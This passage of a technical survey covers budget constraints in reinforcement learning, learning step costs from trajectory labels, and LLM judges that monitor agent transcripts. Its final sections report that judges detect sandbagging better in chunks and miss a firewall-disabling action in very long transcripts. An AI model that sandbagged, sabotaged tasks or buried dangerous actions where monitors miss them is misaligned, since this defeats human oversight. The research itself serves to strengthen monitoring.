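The limit on the right depends on what the agent spends on average before step h, and therefore on the policy. No fixed list of limits can replace it. Suppose one policy always sends $9,000 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, and another sends nothing at step 0 and $9,000 at step 1. Both meet the average budget. Any fixed limits that allow both policies must allow $9,000 at each step, so they also allow a policy that sends $18,000 in total. Wachi and colleagues describe the average budget as a special case of a separate limit on the average cost of each step, but this is true only if those limits can change with the policy.

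This makes the average version a poor rule for a judge. The judge would have to estimate the agent's typical spending from other runs to know the limit, and the estimate would be out of date whenever the agent changed. Even with a correct limit, the judge couldn't tell whether to allow a particular payment. In the example with 100 episodes, suppose the $900,000 payment comes at step 5. The average cost of step 5 is $9,000, and the average remaining budget before it is also $9,000, so the condition holds, even though a judge using that episode's own remaining budget would refuse the payment.

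### Sauté RL: telling the agent what is left

A judge that refuses payments that would exceed the limit doesn't help the agent spend well. The payments agent may spend $6,200 on routine invoices and then be unable to pay an urgent one. To plan ahead, it needs to know how much of the limit is left and learn to use that information.

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") does this by changing the environment in which the agent learns. Without discounting, it works as follows:

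1. Add the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z₀ = B. The policy now chooses actions based on the pair (s, z).
2. After each step, subtract that step's cost: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.
3. While z is at least zero, give the agent its usual reward. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a large penalty, −n.
4. Train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

In an ordinary decision process, the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. With a budget, two runs can reach the same state with different amounts left, and the best action may differ. The first two steps fix this by making z part of the state, so the agent can again choose based on its current state alone.

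Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy that avoids it stays within budget with probability one. Computers can't train on an infinite penalty, so the method uses a finite penalty, n, and only approximates this guarantee. With n = 200, the value used for the double pendulum, a one-in-a-thousand chance of overspending on the last step lowers the expected reward by about 0.2, so a policy could accept that risk for a slightly larger gain. Raising n doesn't fully solve the problem, because experiments with n at 10,000 or above had more outlying episodes, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

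On a simpler pendulum task, three learning algorithms modified in this way never exceeded the limit in test episodes, while the standard methods for average limits sometimes did. The researchers describe the modified policies as safe with probability one, but 100 episodes without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of around 3%. In a harder navigation task, the modified agents exceeded the limit in a few episodes.

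They also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one trained with no limit. Without the remaining budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious, leaving much of its budget unused and doing worse at the task. An agent that can track its remaining budget can use more of it to do the task well while staying within the limit.

A single policy can also work with many budgets, because the budget is just the starting value of z. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60. A company could therefore change an agent's limit without retraining it.

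But Sauté RL penalises overspending without blocking it, so agents can break the limit while they learn, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. A company would still want software that blocks payments over the limit, particularly during training.

### Affordable now, unaffordable later

Refusing a payment is always possible and adds nothing to the total, but in many settings the agent can't keep the total from rising by stopping. Suppose the payments agent signs a contract that takes a $3,000 deposit now and automatically collects another $7,000 at the end of the month. The deposit is within the $9,000 that remains, so the rule allows it. The second payment then brings the total to $10,000, and no later verdict can prevent this.

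Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, deal with this by including unavoidable future costs in the check. They define Q*(s, a) as the lowest expected total cost from now on if the agent takes action a in state s and then does everything it can to keep costs down. With a remaining budget of δ, the agent may take the action only if

Q*(s, a) ≤ δ.

Signing the contract has a Q* of $10,000, so the judge refuses it at the start. Brahmanage and Kumar call the method budget-conditioned reachability because it checks whether the agent can still reach the end of the episode within budget. They prove that when nothing is random and the remaining budget is tracked exactly, this check allows all policies that meet the limit and no others.

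Exact tracking no longer works when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent has $5,000 left and is considering an action that costs $1,000 now, with a 50% chance of no further costs and a 50% chance of an unavoidable $8,000 more. The expected total is $1,000 + $4,000 = $5,000, so the action passes the check. But in half of the runs, the agent then faces $8,000 in costs with only $4,000 left, so every action it could take next fails the check.

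Brahmanage and Kumar replace the exact remaining budget with a "soft" one. Let V*(s′) be the lowest expected cost from the next state s′ onwards. Without discounting, the update is

δ′ = V*(s′) + δ − Q*(s, a).

In the example, the new budget is $8,000 after the bad outcome and $0 after the good one, which averages to the $4,000 the agent has left. The agent always has an allowed action, and the average cost stays within the original budget. But runs with the bad outcome cost $9,000 in total, against a budget of $5,000, because the soft budget limits only the average cost. A company that needs the limit to hold in every run would have to use the worst-case future cost instead of the expected one, which would rule out the action.

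The published results have the same limitation. Brahmanage and Kumar learned policies from recorded data for 38 benchmark tasks, and the average cost was within the limit in all 38. For one task, in which a simulated robot presses buttons, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a spread of ±2.10. That much spread around such a low average means that some results were well over the limit. The guarantee also assumes that Q* and V* are correct, but in these experiments a neural network estimated them.

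### Dividing what is left by the steps left

A judge that allows any affordable step may let the agent use its whole budget at the start. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a way to ration it. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield is software that sits between a trained policy and its environment and checks each action before it runs. In an episode of T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1, let Rₜ be the budget remaining before step t. The shield computes a threshold

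τₜ = g × Rₜ / (T − t),

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the proposed action costs at most τₜ, the shield lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes a safer fallback action, and in either case it subtracts the actual cost from the budget.

The total can't exceed the budget B as long as cₜ ≤ τₜ for every executed action. To prove this, we show by induction that Rₜ is never negative. At the start, R₀ = B, which is not negative. If Rₜ is not negative, then τₜ ≤ Rₜ, because g is at most 1 and at least one step is left. So cₜ ≤ Rₜ, and Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − cₜ is not negative either. After the last step, the total is B − R_T, which is at most B.

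Tomashevskiy's own theorem reaches this conclusion only under the extra condition that the thresholds sum to no more than the budget. This condition can fail when the agent spends less than it is allowed to. Suppose the payments agent has ten steps, g is always 1, and it sends nothing. The thresholds are then $900, $1,000, $1,125 and so on up to $9,000 for the last step. They sum to about $26,361, far more than the budget. The bound on the total still holds because the induction proof doesn't use this condition.

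The same arithmetic conflicts with Tomashevskiy's description of the shield as tightening when the agent uses up its budget. If a step uses at most Rₜ/(T − t), the amount left is at least Rₜ × (T − t − 1)/(T − t). Dividing this by the T − t − 1 steps that remain gives at least Rₜ/(T − t), so each step's share of the budget never shrinks. As long as no action breaks its threshold, only the traffic factor g can tighten the threshold. In effect, the shield divides the budget equally and carries unused amounts forward.

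The shield is cautious with payments. If each chunk counts as one step and g is 1, it blocks the $3,100 transfers in chunk 2, where the threshold is $1,000, and chunk 5, where it is $1,500. It allows the one in chunk 9, where the threshold is $4,500. The plain remaining-budget rule allows the first two and blocks only the third. Both rules keep the total under $9,000, but the shield would block the chunk 2 transfer even if it were the only one in the run. Rationing makes more sense when costs are small and frequent and a burst of them is itself dangerous.

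The guarantee also requires a fallback action whose risk is no higher than the threshold. The payments agent can always decline to pay, but a car boxed in by traffic may have no such option. In the experiments, the shield picks the available action with the lowest predicted risk, which may still be over the threshold.

Tomashevskiy tested the same trained policy with and without the shield in four simulated driving environments (merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack), each with four levels of changing traffic. With the shield, the mean collision rate fell by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. It fell in every environment, but unevenly. In the merging task with the most changeable traffic, it fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

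These results are good evidence that filtering a policy's actions can prevent crashes, but they don't show that the budget helped. The paper compares the shield only with having no shield, so a fixed threshold might have done just as well. The budget limits a cost based on how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road, not the collision rate, and the paper doesn't report whether the total cost stayed within budget. In 15 of the 16 settings, the shielded car's minimum distance was shorter than the unshielded car's. Tomashevskiy interprets this as the shield intervening only when closeness becomes dangerous. This may be right, but it is hard to assess without the accumulated costs. The paper also gives a theoretical bound on how much reward the shield can lose, but it doesn't report measured rewards.

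### Limits from estimates of future and past costs

Designers who need only the average total cost to stay within budget can use value functions, which estimate the total cost an agent should expect from a given state onwards. The simplest alternative is to limit each step's expected cost to the budget divided by the maximum number of steps. Chow and colleagues show that this is safe but often much stricter than the original limit. They propose instead using a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a physical system will settle down.

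Here a Lyapunov function L assigns each state an allowance for the rest of the episode. The allowance is at most B at the start and zero at the end, and at every state x before the end the policy must satisfy

d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where d(x) is the cost of the current state and x′ is the next state. In words, the current cost plus the expected next allowance must fit within the current allowance. To see why this limits the whole episode, rewrite the condition as d(x) ≤ L(x) − E[L(x′)] and add it up over all the steps. Each intermediate allowance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The expected total cost is then at most the starting allowance, which is at most B.

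Chow and colleagues construct L by starting from a baseline policy that is already safe and distributing its unused budget across the steps. Suppose a cautious version of the payments agent sends $4,000 on average over ten steps. This leaves $5,000 of the $9,000, or $500 per step. A new policy passes if, at each state, its choice of action raises the expected future allowance by no more than $500 compared with the baseline's choice. The policy may therefore make a large payment if doing so reduces later payments correspondingly, which an equal split of the $9,000 would forbid.

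Chow and colleagues tested the Lyapunov method on a 25-by-25 grid where an agent had to reach a goal while crossing no more than five obstacles on average. When the rules of the environment were known, policies from older conservative methods, including the equal split, were safe but scored little better than the cautious baseline. The main Lyapunov method stayed within the limit and did well at every density of obstacles. The Lagrangian method also did well but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. However, the Lyapunov approach needs a safe policy to start from, and Chow and colleagues can guarantee the best possible result only if that policy is already close to optimal.

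Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, add an estimate of the past. Their backward value function gives the expected cost that the agent has incurred by the time it reaches a state. The limit at each state is

expected cost so far + expected cost to come − d(x) ≤ B.

Both estimates include the current state's cost d(x), so the formula subtracts it once. The agent estimates past cost from its current state, so it doesn't need to keep a running total.

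This is a weakness if each run has to stay within its limit. Suppose the payments agent has usually spent $4,000 by the time it reaches a certain supplier's invoice, and expects no costs after paying it. A $3,100 transfer brings the estimated total to $7,100, so it passes. But if the agent has spent $6,200 in this run, the real total is $9,300. An estimate adds little when the software already keeps an exact total.

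Satija and colleagues prove that a safe policy remains safe from one training update to the next, provided each update is small enough. The updates may have to be very small. In their grid world, episodes last up to 200 steps, each pit the agent crosses adds a cost of 10, and the budget is 20. If the current policy's average cost is 10, the theorem allows an update to shift at most 0.00125% of the probability between actions in any state. The limits on each state are also stricter in general than the original budget, so the final policy may earn less reward than the best safe one. Satija and colleagues leave open how large this loss is.

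In experiments, the method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov approach did in the grid world, but earned a somewhat lower reward. On simulated robots, it also stayed within the limit for most of training. Because the agents started from random policies, some exceeded the limit before they had learned which actions counted toward it. In one combination of task and learning algorithm, some training runs ended in unsafe states from which the agent never recovered.

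## Learning what each step costs from labels on longer stretches

The budget methods above need to know what each step costs. Payment software can supply this for transfers, but for many harms nobody can write down a cost. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. Leaving the lane may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road, so time spent outside the lane is a poor measure of danger. A person who watches the whole drive may still be able to say whether it was acceptable.

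A label on a long stretch doesn't show where the problem was. If a 1,000-step run is unacceptable, the cause may be one step, a combination of steps, or a total that built up throughout the run. Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it. With safety labels, this is mostly a matter of working out how much each step contributed to a bad outcome.

### Unsafe if any step is unsafe

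*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The method assumes that each pair of a state and an action is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. The designer knows the limit on the total cost but not which pairs are unsafe. An evaluator, who may be a person or a program, first sees the whole trajectory. Software then cuts it into segments of k steps, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to be less consistent when deciding how many unsafe states are too many.

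Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a pair is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product

p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_k, a_k).

The obvious approach is to adjust p until these products match the labels. But over 500 steps, even a probability of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 10⁻²³, and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. If a pair appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

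p(s, a) = g / (g + b),

and the pair gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

If the evaluator follows the rule, an unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. Some safe pairs also get a cost of 1. Suppose an agent opens a settings page in 40 segments and also leaks a password in 30 of them. Only 10 of the 40 segments are safe, so opening the page gets an estimate of 0.25 and therefore a cost of 1, although it is harmless. The learned cost is never too low for any pair in the labelled data, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The policy may be too cautious, though, and only one-step segments are guaranteed to prevent this.

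To save labels, the evaluator sees only trajectories with enough new states, unlike any in the data labelled so far. The evaluator is asked for fewer labels as the agent's behaviour becomes more stable. In one comparison, this rule did better with about 1,950 trajectories than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. However, it could easily overlook harms that come from combining steps. If the evaluator has already seen database queries and outside emails in separate runs, the first run that leaks records by combining them may contain no new states.

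### What RLSF achieved, and with which segments

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios, with a script supplying the labels. In seven of the robot tasks, the budget was zero, so a single unsafe step broke the limit. Here each segment was a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and about 650 to 4,200 labels were enough. In a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, the trained agent was out of bounds for 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two other methods that received a label for every trajectory. In a walking task with a speed limit, the agent exceeded the limit in 0.05% of steps and earned 94% as much reward as the best agent trained on the true cost.

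The other four robot tasks allowed a total cost of 35 or 40 per episode, mostly from bumping into obstacles. RLSF stayed within the limit in three and slightly exceeded it in the fourth, averaging 41.25 against a limit of 40. But all four used one-step segments, because contact with an obstacle is so brief that a label on a long segment doesn't show which step was at fault. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in one of these tasks, the method overestimated costs much more and performance fell sharply. One-step segments require many labels. The same task used about 7.9 million, one for each step in 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps.

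RLSF can therefore handle a budget if each contribution to the total is recognisable as a small harm, such as a bump. The successes with long segments were all in tasks with a budget of zero, where taking any unsafe step is the same as going over the limit.

### A payment run has no correct label

The payments agent's three $3,100 transfers together exceed its $9,000 limit, but no single transfer is unsafe. Under RLSF's rule, the correct label for every chunk and for the whole run is "safe".

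An evaluator who has seen the whole trajectory might depart from the rule and label chunk 9 unsafe, because its transfer put total spending over the limit. If the state doesn't record past spending, the learner then gets three identical transfers, two labeled safe and one labeled unsafe. It estimates that a transfer is safe with probability 2/3 and assigns it a cost of 0.

Labelling the whole run as one segment doesn't help either. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of acceptable runs with two transfers and unacceptable runs with three. In each such pair of runs, a transfer appears twice under a safe label and three times under an unsafe one. The estimated probability that a transfer is safe is then 2/5, so every transfer gets a cost of 1. If acceptable runs are twice as common as unacceptable ones, the estimate is 4/7 and every transfer gets a cost of 0. A transfer's cost thus depends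 on how often runs in the data went over the limit.

Fitting the products directly would not solve this, because no fixed probability for a transfer makes two transfers clearly acceptable and three clearly unacceptable. If a run with two transfers is safe with probability 0.9, each transfer must be safe with probability at least √0.9, or about 0.949. A run with three transfers is then safe with probability at least 0.85, provided its other steps are harmless.

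The designer could fix this by adding the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does. A $3,100 transfer with $2,800 left is then unsafe by itself, and RLSF's rule gives the right label. The state could also record whether the agent has read confidential data. But the designer would have to know in advance what to record, and one reason to use labels is that designers often don't know this.

### TraCeS: letting the cost depend on the past

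TraCeS (short for "Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety") learns what information to keep from earlier steps, without being given the cost of each step or the cost limit. An evaluator labels prefixes of a run according to whether the run has stayed acceptable up to step t. The evaluator can give one label at the end of the run or several at checkpoints. Low and colleagues assume that violations are irreversible, so once a prefix is unacceptable, every longer prefix is too.

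The model predicts

P(no violation by step t) = q₀ × q₁ × … × q_t,

where each q is between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the step added little risk, and a value near 0 means that it probably caused a violation. This resembles the product in RLSF, but a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order and updates a summary of the run so far, calculates each q. The same transfer can therefore get a q near 1 when it comes first and near 0 when it comes third.

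Training uses the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, which is −log P for an acceptable prefix and −log(1 − P) for an unacceptable one. To avoid unstable products, the software adds logarithms and keeps the logarithm of each q at or above −7.

The cost of a step is then −log q, and these costs add up over a run as in an ordinary CMDP. If the designer wants a share d of runs to be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost per run is −log d, or about 0.105 for d = 0.9. By Jensen's inequality, meeting this limit ensures that the average predicted probability of an acceptable run is at least d. This guarantee applies to the average rather than to every run, and it depends on the predictions being right. The limit can also be stricter than d suggests. For d = 0.9, if acceptable runs cost 0 and each violating run costs 7, at most 1.5% of runs can be violations, rather than 10%.

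### How well TraCeS works

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks. In each, a trajectory was acceptable if at most 25 of its steps broke a rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary, so these are budget harms. The agent saw only the labels, which a script generated. With 1,000 labelled trajectories per training run, TraCeS kept the average number of rule-breaking steps below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler model, which learned a limit and a fixed cost for each combination of state and action, did so in only two. TraCeS picks trajectories to label where its cost estimate is most uncertain relative to the size of the estimate. When Low and colleagues picked them at random instead, the average number of rule-breaking steps rose above 25 in two tasks.

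In the main experiments, which used more labels, the comparison with RLSF was mixed. RLSF was given the limit and met it in seven of the eight tasks where both methods ran, even though its labels were based on totals, which don't fit its rule. It was often very cautious, with average costs below 6 in five tasks. In one walking task, however, it earned more reward than TraCeS (2,798 compared to 2,211) at a far lower cost (0.3 compared to 24.1).

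These are averages, and some of TraCeS's are very close to the limit of 25, such as 24.7 in one task. Some individual runs may well have exceeded the limit, but Low and colleagues report average costs rather than the share of acceptable runs. When 5% of labels were wrong, the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 in a hopping task but stayed below 25 in the other three tasks tested. People often disagree about whether a long run was safe, so real labels may be at least this noisy.

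In a small study, a human annotator labelled 100 trajectories for each of three training runs by whether a simulated robot fell over. After training, the robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler model. A fall is visible in a short stretch of the run, so the study provides little evidence about budget or combination harms.

TraCeS could represent combination harm in principle. If the network's summary records that the agent has read confidential data, the network can give a later email a low q. But none of the experiments involved such a harm, and the network's memory had only two layers of four numbers each. A language agent's history would need a much larger memory. TraCeS also assumes that violations are irreversible, which rules out limits on a final total that a refund can bring back down.

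### What the labels leave open

Low and colleagues describe the learned values as useful signals for control and do not claim to recover the true costs. The payments agent shows why the labels may not determine those costs, even if the learned values fit the labels perfectly.

Suppose each run gets one label at the end. The model must give an acceptable run a probability of 1, so every q in that run is 1. Some acceptable runs contain two transfers and then stop, so the first two transfers must each have a q of 1. In a run with three transfers, the model can give the third a q below 1, but it can equally give that value to a harmless step in chunk 10, since the final product is the same. A judge that relied on these values might let the third transfer through. A label at the end of chunk 9 would rule this out.

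The limit is also uncertain. If every transfer is $3,100, and two together are labeled acceptable but three are labeled unacceptable, any limit from $6,200 to just under $9,300 fits the data.

Even when the model finds the right step, it finds the one that pushed the total over the limit. In the experiments, the learned costs tended to peak near where the total passed 25. That gives a judge what it needs to stop a run in time, but it doesn't help an auditor find wasteful spending earlier in the run, because the first two transfers used just as much of the budget as the third.

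### Choosing how much to label at once

Short segments locate blame precisely, but they need more labels and hide totals. For a run of 1,000 steps, the options compare as follows:

| What the evaluator labels | Labels per run | Where the fault may lie | Does the label reflect totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 1,000 | That step | No |
| Separate 20-step segments | 50 | 20 steps | Only within the segment |
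| The run so far, every 20 steps | 50 | 20 steps | Yes |
| The whole run | 1 | Anywhere | Yes |

Labelling prefixes, as TraCeS does, shows where a violation occurs and still lets the evaluator judge the accumulated harm, but the evaluator has to keep track of everything since the start. Fewer labels are enough if later steps can't undo a violation. A run that is acceptable at the end was then acceptable throughout, so it needs only one label. If a 1,000-step run is unacceptable, the evaluator can find the first violation with about ten more labels by judging the first 500 steps, then the first 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on.

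The benefit of closely spaced labels varied between tasks. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, spacing TraCeS's labels 100 steps apart instead of 20 didn't worsen results for a simulated ant, but it raised a walking robot's average cost from 22.6 to 28.0 and lowered its reward. When each of 5,000 trajectories had only one label, at the end, the average cost stayed below 25 in two of four tasks and reached 50.8 in the worst.

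Long segments can also make labels uninformative, because almost all segments get the same label. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a 100-step segment is safe 37% of the time, but a 500-step segment is safe only 0.7% of the time. Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments for driving partly because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

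Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a related result about using only the final outcome to learn whether an early step was good. If at most a fraction η of the signal survives each later step, the number of labelled runs needed grows at least as fast as (1/η) raised to the number of steps remaining. In one of Emadi's examples, a million labelled runs are enough only for steps within about 110 steps of the end when η = 0.9, and within 32 when η = 0.7. Checkpoints reset this decay. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, spacing checkpoints evenly is best for the step that is hardest to judge. Otherwise, they should be closer together where the signal fades fastest.

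How much the number of segments matters depends on the type of label. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analyse an agent that learns rewards from labels on m equal segments of an H-step episode in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. With yes-or-no labels, their bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest reward a step can give. They also prove that a nearly identical factor is unavoidable in the worst case. In their experiments, H was 100 and r was 0.5, so the factor is about 3.5 with 20 segments and about 70 billion with one. If each label instead gives the segment's total reward, the number of segments hardly matters, because the agent only needs to predict totals for whole episodes and these labels measure totals directly.

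An algorithm can still learn from only yes-or-no labels on whole episodes. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give an efficient algorithm for when the labels follow a formula whose form is known but whose parameters are not. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people grade each episode on a scale of several levels. For the payments agent, a grade such as "close to the limit" would give information that "acceptable" leaves out.

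When the labels are numerical totals, the agent can estimate the value of each step by least squares, as Efroni, Merlis and Mannor proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020). For example, if two searches and an email cost $7, and one search and an email cost $5, then a search costs $2 and an email costs $3. If every run contained equal numbers of searches and emails, the agent couldn't work out the two prices separately from the totals.

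Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from totals is at most polynomially harder than learning from step labels, provided the data adequately cover the states and actions that the new policy will use. But their error bound grows with H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps in a run, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so runs ten times as long may require 1,000 times as many labelled runs for the same guarantee. Agents that explore as they learn can need far more runs with totals than with step labels, even when the runs are very short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the agent learns from totals, but only with the square of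 that number if each step is labelled.

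## Reading a transcript in chunks or all at once

Learning a cost for each step takes many labelled runs. A language model can judge a transcript without these labels, given written instructions on what to look for. It can read the whole transcript at once or one chunk at a time. To judge in chunks, software cuts the transcript, the model scores each chunk separately using the same instructions, and a rule combines the scores into a verdict on the run. The designer chooses where to cut and how to combine the scores, and both choices affect which harms the judge can find.

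### Four ways to combine chunk scores

Suppose a judge gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the chunk contains something harmful. Four rules for combining the scores give these results for four invented runs:

| Run | Chunk scores | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Probability of at least one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one bad chunk | 0.02, 0.02, 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
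| B: slightly suspicious throughout | 0.30 five times | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| C: harmless | 0.02 five times | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D: harmless and long | 0.02 fifty times | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The last column is 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − s_K), where s₁ to s_K are the chunk scores.

The max rule gives a run the score of its worst chunk. It suits single-step harm, and combination harm that fits inside one chunk, because adding harmless chunks doesn't change the score. With a fixed threshold, a run passes exactly when every chunk passes, so the rule certifies safety under the same conditions as judging each chunk separately.

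Taking the mean hides a single bad chunk. Run A has a lower mean than run B, and 95 more harmless chunks would lower A's mean to about 0.03. The mean makes sense only when the limit is on a rate, such as the share of a customer-service agent's replies that may contain a mistake.

The sum suits budget harm only if the scores are amounts. For the payments agent, the judge could report the dollars sent in each chunk, and the sum would show the overspending that the maximum misses. Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of harmful chunks, and on that measure the harmless run D looks slightly worse than run A.

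The probability of at least one bad chunk suits single-step harm when the judge is unsure about several chunks. It treats the chunks as independent, which they often aren't. If the judge's doubts in run B all concern the same deployment script, and the script is either fine or harmful, the right answer is 0.30, not 0.83. The chunk scores also have to be accurate as probabilities, since an error of 0.02 per chunk is enough to give run D a score of 0.64. False alarms become more common as the number of chunks grows, both with this method and under the max rule.

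If a leak's two steps are in different chunks and the judge considers both routine, none of these rules can detect the leak, because the run's scores would be the same as run C's.

### Where to cut

Splitting a transcript after every 20 messages will sometimes separate an action from its result. For example, an agent might run a script called cleanup.sh, and the next message might show that the script deleted 14,000 customer records. If the split falls between those two messages, one chunk ends with a harmless-looking command and the next begins with a deletion that has no visible cause.

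STITCH, a method for analysing the trajectories of coding agents, looks for better places to cut. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, built it to select training data. A safe point is one where no tool call is waiting for its result, for example just after a result or when the user gives a new instruction. If the previous cut was at position tₖ₋₁, the next is at

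tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max}),

where Sₖ is the set of safe points at least L_min messages after the previous cut. In words, the software cuts at the first safe point once the chunk is long enough, and cuts anyway if the chunk reaches its maximum length.

For example, suppose L_min is 15, L_max is 20, and the last cut came after message 40. If message 55 is a command and message 56 is its result, STITCH cuts after message 56, whereas fixed chunks of 15 would separate the two. The rule makes bad cuts rarer but doesn't prevent them all. If the agent has started several commands and the last result doesn't arrive until message 63, STITCH cuts after message 60, before that result.

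When a result directly follows its command, overlapping the chunks by one message also works, and with chunks of 20 messages it adds only about 5% to the amount of text read. Neither method keeps together two actions that are far apart, so STITCH passes a short summary from each chunk to the next. To assess the whole run, STITCH has a model read the descriptions and scores of all the chunks instead of taking a maximum or a sum, so it can detect that an agent was looping.

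After training on data selected by STITCH, a model with 30 billion parameters solved 43.4% of the tasks in a standard software repair test. It solved 34.4% after training on data selected by a simpler method, and 26.6% before training. This is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole picks useful data. However, the team didn't report how much the safe cuts contributed, and the scores measured the quality of the agent's work, not its safety.

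### An experiment on METR's transcripts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published MALT, a collection of long agent transcripts labelled for several kinds of unwanted behaviour. A small experiment in 2026 used 553 transcripts from MALT, each up to 150,000 tokens long, to compare reading in chunks with reading all at once. Of these, 293 were harmless and 260 contained some form of what METR classes as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

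The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that can take in a million tokens at once. It scored every transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, with the chunk scores combined by the max rule. The threshold was 50 in both cases.

| Behaviour | Harmful transcripts | Cases missed in the whole transcript that chunking caught |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving part of a task unsolved | about 50 | about 93% |
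| Pretending to be a weaker model | about 50 | about 86% |
| Refusing | about 50 | about 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | about 50 | few |
| Reasoning about unneeded aspects of the task | 53 | none |
| Giving up early | 17 | none |

Reading the whole transcript at once caught only one case that chunking missed. In the last two categories, both methods scored every transcript near zero and caught nothing.

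The chunked judge raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, even though chunking gave it just as many extra chances to exceed the threshold on those. This suggests that it didn't catch more cases just by being readier to flag. The experimenters' proposed explanation is that the signs of sandbagging are concentrated in a short stretch, and that thousands of other tokens dilute them when the judge reads the whole transcript at once, but they didn't measure how concentrated the signs were. Length can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped with shorter transcripts, and both methods caught refusals more often in long transcripts than in short ones.

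The experiment took 30 hours and used one judge, one chunk size, one threshold and one way of combining scores. The chunks had fixed lengths, and tool results counted as separate messages, so some cuts may have separated an action from its result. Almost all the misbehaviour was a response to instructions, which the experimenters removed from the transcripts before judging. In the category with the largest gain, the agent had instructions to leave part of the problem unsolved so that the user could learn, which METR intended as a harmless form of sandbagging. Only the 17 agents that gave up early misbehaved without instructions, and chunking didn't help with those at all.

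### Dangerous actions in very long transcripts

Much stronger judges also miss more in long transcripts. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When 800,000 tokens of harmless coding sessions preceded a transcript in which a coding agent disables a firewall, the judges missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcript. In a second test, Martin and Roger inserted obviously harmful commands into real coding sessions. All three judges caught these commands less often in long sessions, and none caught all of them at the longest length.

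The ratios don't show how many actions each judge missed. A judge that goes from missing 1% to missing 30% has a ratio of 30, while one that goes from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2. Martin and Roger adjusted each judge's instructions to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2%, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. Their comparisons between lengths for the same judge are therefore more reliable than those between judges.

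Detection was worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a judge that answered without first reasoning caught 5% of cases. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. More reasoning usually helped, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when all the harmless text came first.

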